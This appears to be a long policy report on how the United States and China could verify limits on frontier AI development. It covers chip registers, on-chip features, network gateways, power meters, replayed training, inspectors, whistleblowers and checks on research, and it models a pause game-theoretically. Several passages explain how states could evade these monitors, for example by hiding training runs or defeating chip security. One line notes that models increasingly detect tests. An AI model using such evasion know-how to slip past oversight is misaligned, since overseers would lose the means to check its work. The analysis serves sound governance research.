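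China has already objected to tracking features in chips. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator cited American calls for such features when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a location feature controlled by an American company and designed to enforce American export controls. They might accept one if both countries could inspect its code and a joint body oversaw its servers, particularly if it also applied to chips in the United States.

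### The chips China makes itself

All of these checks are weaker for chips made in China. Records from TSMC, Nvidia and the Korean memory makers cover most of the world's supply, and until recently they also covered part of China's production. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both.

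Foreign suppliers' records are becoming less useful for counting Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and to use up its stockpile. Around 990,000 of those chips would probably use memory from Chinese companies, mostly CXMT, and the newer models depend much more on SMIC, China's largest chip factory operator, for their logic dies. Suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have no record of those parts. From 2027, foreign records might cover little of Huawei's output apart from chips made with parts it still smuggles in.

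Huawei's 2026 production is an estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6% of Nvidia's output, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the estimate for Nvidia is right. So the estimate for one Chinese company's output in one year could be too low by about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the hidden cluster in the worked example. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public.

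Counting high-bandwidth memory would be the most promising shortcut, because a shortage of it is what limits Huawei's production. But half of the chips Huawei plans to make this year are a model that probably uses a slower, more common type of memory, which also goes into other products, so this count alone would miss them.

The better solution is to put monitors in the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Monitors at the plants of SMIC, CXMT and their main Chinese competitors could count wafers and memory stacks much as others would in Taiwan and South Korea. China would have to let foreigners into an industry it is building to escape foreign control, and would presumably ask for the same access to TSMC's plants and Nvidia's books.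 It would also have to open its past production records, because monitors could not count chips that left the factories before they arrived.

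## Checking what chips and researchers are doing

A complete register would show inspectors where every AI chip was, but not what it was being used for. The same chips can answer users' questions one week and train a banned model the next. Existing rules rely on developers' own figures for how much compute they use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union, Britain and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check those figures. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, says such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

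A government could prove its compliance by letting a rival's engineers read everything on its machines, but no great power would agree to that, because anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them, and some of the machines may be doing military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work produced the results its owner claims, that the models, data and code follow the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Finding hidden sites relies mostly on satellites, sales records and informers. The other three tasks arise at sites that inspectors already know about.

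### Proof without disclosure

Most proposals start with a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. A developer could therefore give inspectors a hash of its training code every day without revealing the code. If the inspectors ask months later to check a particular day, the developer must produce the file that matches that day's hash, so it cannot substitute a more innocent version written afterwards.

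Harack and colleagues would have the file examined in a neutral data centre that both governments build, inspect and guard together. Programs that both sides had reviewed would test the file there, and the inspectors would receive only the result, perhaps a single yes or no. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so leaking the whole model at one yes-or-no answer per second would take about 250,000 years. A few answers could still reveal a military secret, such as whether a site works on finding submarines. The two governments would also have to agree on where to put the building, since the host country could seize whatever was inside.

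Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | What they must assume | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Which code and data produced a result | Nobody has tampered with the chips | Basic versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | No traffic bypasses the taps | Designs and early research |
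| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | They can predict how much power that work needs | Rough checks now, precise ones after more research |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows and reports | Enough people know, and one of them will talk | Ready |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | The employees cannot all lie convincingly | Ready |
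| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts pick up | The other side's security has gaps | Already in use |

Several weak layers of verification can add up to a strong check. If three layers each had an even chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence may not fail independently, because a government could weaken all three at once by giving a secret project to a few loyal, closely watched people.

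### Features built into the chips

Many AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter them. With confidential computing, the chip can also sign a statement of what it ran. Together, these features could produce a certificate for every job, showing which code and data produced which model. This would be more precise than any other method, because the others have to infer a chip's work from outside.

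In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, Britain's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. The pilot showed that the method works between willing partners. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need it to work even when the chip's owner, designer and manufacturer might all be helping their government to cheat. Washington would rely on certificates from Huawei's chips, and Beijing on certificates from Nvidia's. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

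The security record is also discouraging. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock of chips is now far larger. Current versions of confidential computing also cover only one AI chip, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, while frontier training uses many thousands together.

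A more ambitious proposal is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. This would suit a training threshold very well and take up little space. In one design, each chip has 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of under 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The obstacle is the time it would take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries and companies, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include them.

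The same circuits could switch a chip off, or slow it to 1% of its speed, unless an authority kept renewing its licence. Whoever issued the licences could disable another country's data centres by refusing to renew them. Some designs would require several governments to approve each decision, but nobody has worked out how the governments would do this.

### Taps and meters outside the chips

Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. They can be simple, both sides can inspect the design, and older factories can make the parts. Owners could also add them to chips they already have. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused effort, though they acknowledge many open questions about doing so at scale.

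Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message's address label that senders can normally choose, and evens out the timing, so that nobody can hide information there.
2. It calculates a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of the same signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaving.
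3. The owner stores the content itself.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The owner sends the matching content to a secure facility, where trusted machines repeat the work and compare the results.

The sample can be small, as in nuclear inspections. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of including at least one, however much traffic the site handles. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made, which removes the worst problem with on-chip features. But the gateway needs cameras or guards to make sure no hidden cable or radio link bypasses it.

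The gateway also leaves an important gap because it would not stop a secret training run, only make it hard to get the results out of the building. A government preparing to leave an agreement could train a banned model, keep it on the site's own disks and remove it on the day it left the agreement. Taps between the chips could detect the training, because chips exchange large amounts of data as they train a model together. But according to Baker and colleagues, companies would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment to make room for the strongest version of these taps. Close monitoring might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

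Power meters are cruder but simpler. Training produces a distinctive pattern of power use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using power and other readings has recognised it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured the software's accuracy when an owner disguises the work. Even 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with many false alarms to investigate. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them banned, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both banned and permitted jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the banned jobs and about 500 permitted ones.

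Researchers have begun to test harder cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reported measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The measurements cover training, ordinary use, work unrelated to AI, and training hidden inside work declared as serving users. This is the right kind of test for a treaty, although readings from a single chip are much easier to interpret than readings from a building with 100,000 of them.

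Meters can also show whether declared work accounts for all of a site's electricity, but only within a margin of error. Even a small error matters at a large site. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so a 1% error could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

### Running the work again

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the order in which it used the training data, and hand over hashes of everything. Inspectors would choose an interval at random. Trusted machines would repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of that interval, using the same data, and inspectors would check whether the result matched the weights saved at the end.

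If repeating a sample of the work gives a matching result, that is good evidence that the developer used the code and data it declared. It isn't evidence that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need meters or taps to account for the rest of the chips' time. The method takes little computing power for what it achieves. If each of 3,200 samples took an eight-chip server an hour, a trusted cluster of 100 chips could repeat them all in under 11 days.

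However, repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Inspectors would have to accept results that nearly match, which would make some cheating possible. Researchers have also found ways to fake the record of a training run that never took place, and detecting these fakes requires further tests. To repeat work done on Huawei chips, inspectors would need either the same chips, which might contain hidden functions, or a version of the code that runs on other hardware.

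A more elegant solution in principle is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, which reveals nothing about its contents. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong writes that modern cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened" without exposing a model's weights or data. That is true of hashes and fairly small computations, but proofs for a large training run still take far too much computing, so researchers propose a jointly trusted cluster instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such proofs of training as needing research and development, the third of its four levels of readiness.

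### Inspectors in the building

The same taxonomy gives physical inspection its top rating, "currently deployable". Inspectors could match chips to the register, check seals and cameras, look for unlisted cables and confirm that machines declared idle are off. They could also stay permanently, like the full-time inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

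Inspectors cannot tell by looking at chips whether they are training a banned model or translating emails. Physical inspection mainly makes the other checks trustworthy, for example by confirming that no second cable carries data past a network tap. The strictest form of auditing would combine surprise visits, tests that destroy sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but its proponents said it was not yet feasible.

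Inspection and secrecy conflict most over military computing. Exempting it would leave a loophole as large as either government wanted to make it, but if it were included, a rival's inspectors would enter some of a country's most secret buildings. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They also recommend research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before a military moved them to an undisclosed location. Each container would need monitoring equipment that recorded what the chips did without revealing where they were.

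### Employees who know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each person on a banned project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% with 287 people and 26% with 30.

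Governments can raise that 1%. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, with questions limited to the agreement to protect trade secrets. Employees might also need to see part of what their employer had declared, so that they could tell if it was false.

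Personnel-based checks need no new technology, so governments could begin them quickly. They would probably work less well where the state can punish a whistleblower's family, and an offer of asylum helps only people who can leave the country. These checks will also become less effective as AI does more of the work. A project that once needed 300 engineers might need 30, and the AI systems that replaced the others would not report violations unless someone had trained them to.

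### Checking research

The MIRI draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with such a ban. Scher, who was the first author of the draft treaty, openly acknowledges that this part would be hard to verify.

Early experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers made around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much work in under four days. The MIRI draft requires declaration only of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so a researcher could legally own an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

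However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which gives inspectors a second opportunity. If inspectors checked the code of every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, a secret laboratory could not use those clusters to exploit its discoveries. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms. Code review would not stop a government with a large secret data centre of its own.

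The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates it in the thousands or tens of thousands. Making the research illegal would deter most of them and their investors, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That guess is informal, and it matters who would continue, because a ban would deter a professor much more than a team working on its government's orders.

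Inspectors would have the most ways to check research at known companies. They could place auditors in the offices, require researchers to register plans in advance, and have an AI system read all new code and report only possible violations. The AI system could protect secrets better than a human reader, because inspectors could erase its memory afterwards. But both governments would have to trust the system and confirm that it had read everything. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods don't explain, though models can increasingly detect tests.

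To detect secret government projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. International inspectors could search a suspected laboratory under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under that treaty. Governments may hesitate to demand an inspection of a great power even if an AI agreement allows it.

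Automating AI research would make these checks harder. While research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit people who might talk. Once AI models can do the research, the project may need only chips and a capable model. Scher also sees an advantage in automation, because a government can monitor all of an AI system's inputs and outputs without the legal and moral objections to monitoring a person that way. But running such models takes relatively few chips, so the monitoring would have to cover nearly all chips.

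Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions, and finds reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The greatest difficulty is secret data centres, where people or AI systems could run experiments unseen by inspectors. Scher also warns of political abuse, since rules about ideas are more open to it than rules about large data centres.

### Prototypes, money and joint work

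Research on verifying computation has received very little funding. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for external devices that guard an AI chip, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. Both sums are small beside the IAEA's yearly verification budget. As of early 2025, most of the problems they list received little or no attention. Ordinary computer security usually relies on trusting someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but treaty verification has to allow for all of them colluding with their government.

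The field became more active in 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *TIME*'s *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, profiled a small group of engineers building monitoring equipment for data centres. One company, Amodo, supplied the sensors for the H200 experiment and offers researchers AI chips fitted with them. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, which has an obvious interest in the subject, asks governments to support this kind of work. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration version of their gateway would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, identify checks on the users and uses of exported chips that could be ready in about a year. They designed these checks for American export controls but think they could also help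 to monitor an international agreement.

American and Chinese specialists have started to study verification together. On November 24, 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a study in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It covers verification through human oversight, technical proof and data centre infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. The study concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing, with government and industry involved.

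A sensible next step would be for engineers from both countries to attack the same prototype, much like the joint American and Soviet measurements at nuclear test sites. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by the best available experts, possibly including intelligence agencies, and only then mass production. But intelligence agencies may not be reliable testers, because an agency that found a flaw in the other country's monitors would have good reason to keep it secret and use it later.

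### Whether slower methods would already do

Researchers disagree about how much of this has to be in place before an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods would be enough at declared sites. They would put every AI chip in a monitored building and combine resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip features and repeated samples of work. If doubts remained, the owner would switch off the chips, and as a last resort the whole site would shut down. All the chips in a building depend on its power supply, so this final step requires no trust in software.

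Others are more cautious. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describe many methods as little more than ideas, but think imperfect ones could work well in combination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper-proof equipment is the wrong standard to demand. As with nuclear seals, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, provided inspectors return to look for it.

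These positions mostly concern different rules, so they conflict less than they appear to. Governments could verify a complete shutdown with guards and electricity meters. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a forum post from December 1, 2026, David (in Somerville) (2026) says that a pause on training today would probably mean closing data centres, and that the new tools would allow them to reopen. The MIRI draft is harder to verify than a shutdown because it would let people keep using existing models. Most of the world's AI chips would keep running, and inspectors would have to confirm continuously that none of them was training a new model.

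How easily a limit can be verified depends as much on its level as on the tools. With the same 1% error in its electricity accounts, a site with 100,000 H100s would need more than eight years to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of recent frontier models. If governments wanted an agreement before better equipment was ready, they could verify a limit near today's frontier with meters, inspectors and whistleblowers. For a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, they would have to give inspectors access to the code or switch off most of the chips.

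## What keeps the great powers from joining

The United States and China could probably verify some limits on AI within a few years, but neither has asked for them. The United States fears losing its lead, while China fears an agreement that would keep it in second place. They also quarrel over chips and Taiwan, and both want AI for their armed forces.

### Losing a lead or freezing a gap

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," according to the magazine article *MAD problem*. A government that believes this will see any pause as an advantage for its rival. It may also worry that working together on safety would teach the rival how to build better systems. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests reducing that danger by discussing less technical subjects, such as risk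 management, how to run a safety institute, and which model behaviour should cause alarm.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan shows that a leading country that stops developing AI has more time before its rival catches up than its lead suggests. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. On these figures, the leader could safely pause alone for some months, but not for years. If both countries stop, the gap stays the same.

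An agreement that kept China behind the United States in AI would be a problem for Beijing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University writes in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that China suspects American talk of safety is a way to lock it in second place. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie expert on nuclear arms control quoted in *MAD problem*, traces this wariness partly to the "unequal treaties" that stronger foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets.

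The fear has some basis in the history of arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Negotiators could set terms that account for one side's lead instead of a simple freeze. In 1972 the United States let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers because American forces were ahead in bombers and in warheads per missile. An AI agreement could set one ceiling for both countries at about the level of the best American models. China could catch up to that level, but neither country could go beyond it. That would answer China's objection, but the United States would be agreeing to lose its lead.

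### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's paper asks how long two rivals would keep to a pause if each could cheat. The players are a leading and a following country, and the pause is to last 36 months. Gan solves the game separately for each date at which the countries review the agreement. It has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring. Each then chooses, in secret, to pause or to advance.
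3. If only one country advances, inspectors may discover it in time for the other to respond.
4. After a timely discovery the other country can restart its own programme, and the two race. Without one, the cheater wins.

The payoffs in Gan's main example, before the cost of monitoring, are as follows.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
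| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of controlling advanced AI at 4, which the countries split equally unless one wins outright. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8. Each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would advance.

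Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that the monitoring would produce if someone cheated, and *w* the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. The chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A country will comply if cooperation pays at least as much as the gamble of cheating:

2.5 ≥ (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) × 1.0 + e⁻ᵐʷ × 3.2, which requires *m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*.

In the example, each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces its payoff by 27*m*. A country will join only if the reduction is no larger than the gain, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Cooperation is possible if monitoring within that limit is enough to deter cheating, which requires a response window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.9 months.

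At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, which gives monitoring enough time to work. A 32% chance of detecting cheating within that time would deter a government that reasons as Gan assumes, because a country that is caught loses so much. At that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

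Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating in month 18 has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but far more computing power to close it with. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. At month 18.9 it reaches the critical level of 6.9 months, after which the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh the benefits of cooperation.

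| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower expects 45% of control instead of half | 10.8 |
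| The follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind | Never begins |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.4 months. Unlike the other figures, the one for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, does not mark when cooperation fails. By then only about four months of the pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, and the game no longer applies.

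These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs only money, which leaves out the military secrets inspectors might learn. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond to cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that time also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

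Another assumption is that a country loses as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response would pull ahead, but the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

The example may also understate what China can do alone. In it, the follower's own research proceeds as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, but Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. By Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, a country with a seventh of the compute and a six-month lag would catch up in about ten months, and cooperation could last only until about month 8. Learning from the leader would shorten both periods.

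Making a race more dangerous does not always make a pause easier to sustain. Gan also tests the model with the much larger dangers of the scenario it is based on, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In every version where a pause can hold, mutual racing is also a stable outcome, so two governments that expect each other to race will do so.

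The model is still a useful warning to negotiators that the time to respond can shrink while the visible gap stays the same. In the model, that time shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also stopped the growth in chips would keep it from shrinking. The MIRI draft would let its Council cap chip production, and on Gan's reasoning that power could matter as much as the limits on training.

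### Chips as a grievance and as a payment

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which joined "unwillingly", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. It later loosened the rules somewhat, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) criticized that decision.

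Researchers at Fudan University give the Chinese view of that offer. Around ten Chinese companies received approval to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, which together could have increased the compute in China at the end of 2025 by more than a third. But the American rules required a share of the revenue for the US government and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering. By late May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none. President Trump said China had chosen not to buy, but the Fudan researchers argue that the American conditions led to that choice. They call chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity".

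If China wants chips most, an obvious bargain is "chips for safety", in which the United States eases its chip controls and China makes stronger safety commitments. The writer Sebastian Mallaby goes further in an article summarised by Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*. He argues that Washington cannot stop China from building powerful AI, and should drop the controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states.

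In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". He blames the failure of the Geneva talks on the two sides' mismatched aims. He would limit the talks to dangers that both countries already want to prevent, starting with how to test models, so that neither side would have to make concessions to the other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends that the two countries regularly share research rather than negotiate over concessions, and that they discuss export controls separately. American officials seem to agree, since they kept chip controls out of the New York talks in September, according to Stanciuc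 (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

The trade also has practical flaws. Chips delivered to China would keep working for years even if Beijing soon dropped its safety promises, and Washington often could not check whether those promises were being kept. Export controls may also be losing their bargaining value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling, and the Fudan researchers report that Chinese-made AI chips already accounted for more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025. Beijing has little reason to make concessions to end controls that barely work, though Washington would have little reason to lift them if they worked well.

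A narrower trade might work despite these objections. The United States could sell chips in instalments, only to declared data centres, and stop if inspectors lost access. China would then have to allow verification, not just promise to comply, to keep receiving chips. In AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, also of Carnegie, suggests that Washington approve only chips no better than those China already makes in quantity. That would limit what the United States gave away, but make the offer less attractive to Beijing.

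### Two accounts of who is unreliable

Chinese scholars say the American government asks for talks and then undermines them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, sees a contradiction between discussing shared risks and treating China's AI development itself as a threat. After the presidents agreed in May to start a dialogue, Xiao writes, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment, and officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

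Chinese officials had already seen Trump let Biden's Geneva dialogue lapse. American statements can also change within a single conversation. The Fudan researchers point out that on his way home from Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up", then that they "did come up" and that something could happen. A Chinese official would have trouble telling from this what the United States was offering.

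Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington went against that advice when it moved to tighten its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao also criticises Beijing because it has called for substantive talks without publishing its own agenda, which has let the Americans set most of the terms.

American complaints are about compliance and theft. In September Bessent said China had bought the soybeans it promised under the trade truce but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and US officials said rare earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). A White House memorandum in the spring accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models using the models' outputs. In November 2025 Anthropic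 reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and that roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

Neither record rules out an agreement that each side can check for itself, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much and still reached such agreements. But distrust makes an agreement harder to reach, because each government will demand more inspection than it would from a friendly one while suspecting the other's inspectors of spying. Unofficial contacts have survived better than official ones. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

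### The Senate and domestic politics

An American president who wanted a treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton signed it. China has also signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Senate approved the New START arms treaty in 2010 by 71 to 26, after President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Senators who disliked an AI treaty might demand a similar concession, such as more money for military AI.

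The United States can join an international agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress approved the 1972 limits on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses. However, an AI agreement in any form would restrict private companies, so the government would probably need a new law to enforce it. Chinese negotiators would also remember that President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after President Obama had agreed to it without Senate approval.

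The idea of an AI race with China makes those votes harder to find. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and argues that companies and defence contractors then promoted a possibly mistaken view of China's aims. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says cooperation with China is "anathema" to many in American industry and government, partly because technology leaders who backed Trump want few rules of any kind. Opinion on the right varies, though. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong AI treaty with Xi.

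China's legislature is very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi supports, so ratification would be a much smaller obstacle there than in the US Senate. The difficulties would come earlier, inside the state. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the risks but officials make the decisions. Allowing foreign inspectors into chip factories would also conflict with Beijing's policy of self-reliance.

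Americans often sound more certain than the evidence allows about whether China would slow down if the United States did. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, calls the belief that China would not slow down "complete BS". Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives his view some support in the Tsinghua collection, writing that China's strategy centres on spreading AI through the economy rather than betting everything on the most capable model. A cap on frontier training would interfere less with that strategy than with OpenAI's. But China has not offered such a cap, and its developers are still trying to catch up.

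### Military value

Both armed forces expect AI to improve intelligence, logistics, targeting and command. Xi wants China's military basically modernised by 2035, with AI among the central technologies. Qi Haotian, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues' collection, argues that neither side is willing to look weak in AI, and that each treats the other's new systems as a reason to spend more. He warns that the two could "win the race but lose security". In an ordinary security dilemma, both sides arm only to protect what they have. Qi thinks this situation is worse because each side also hopes AI will change the balance in its favour.

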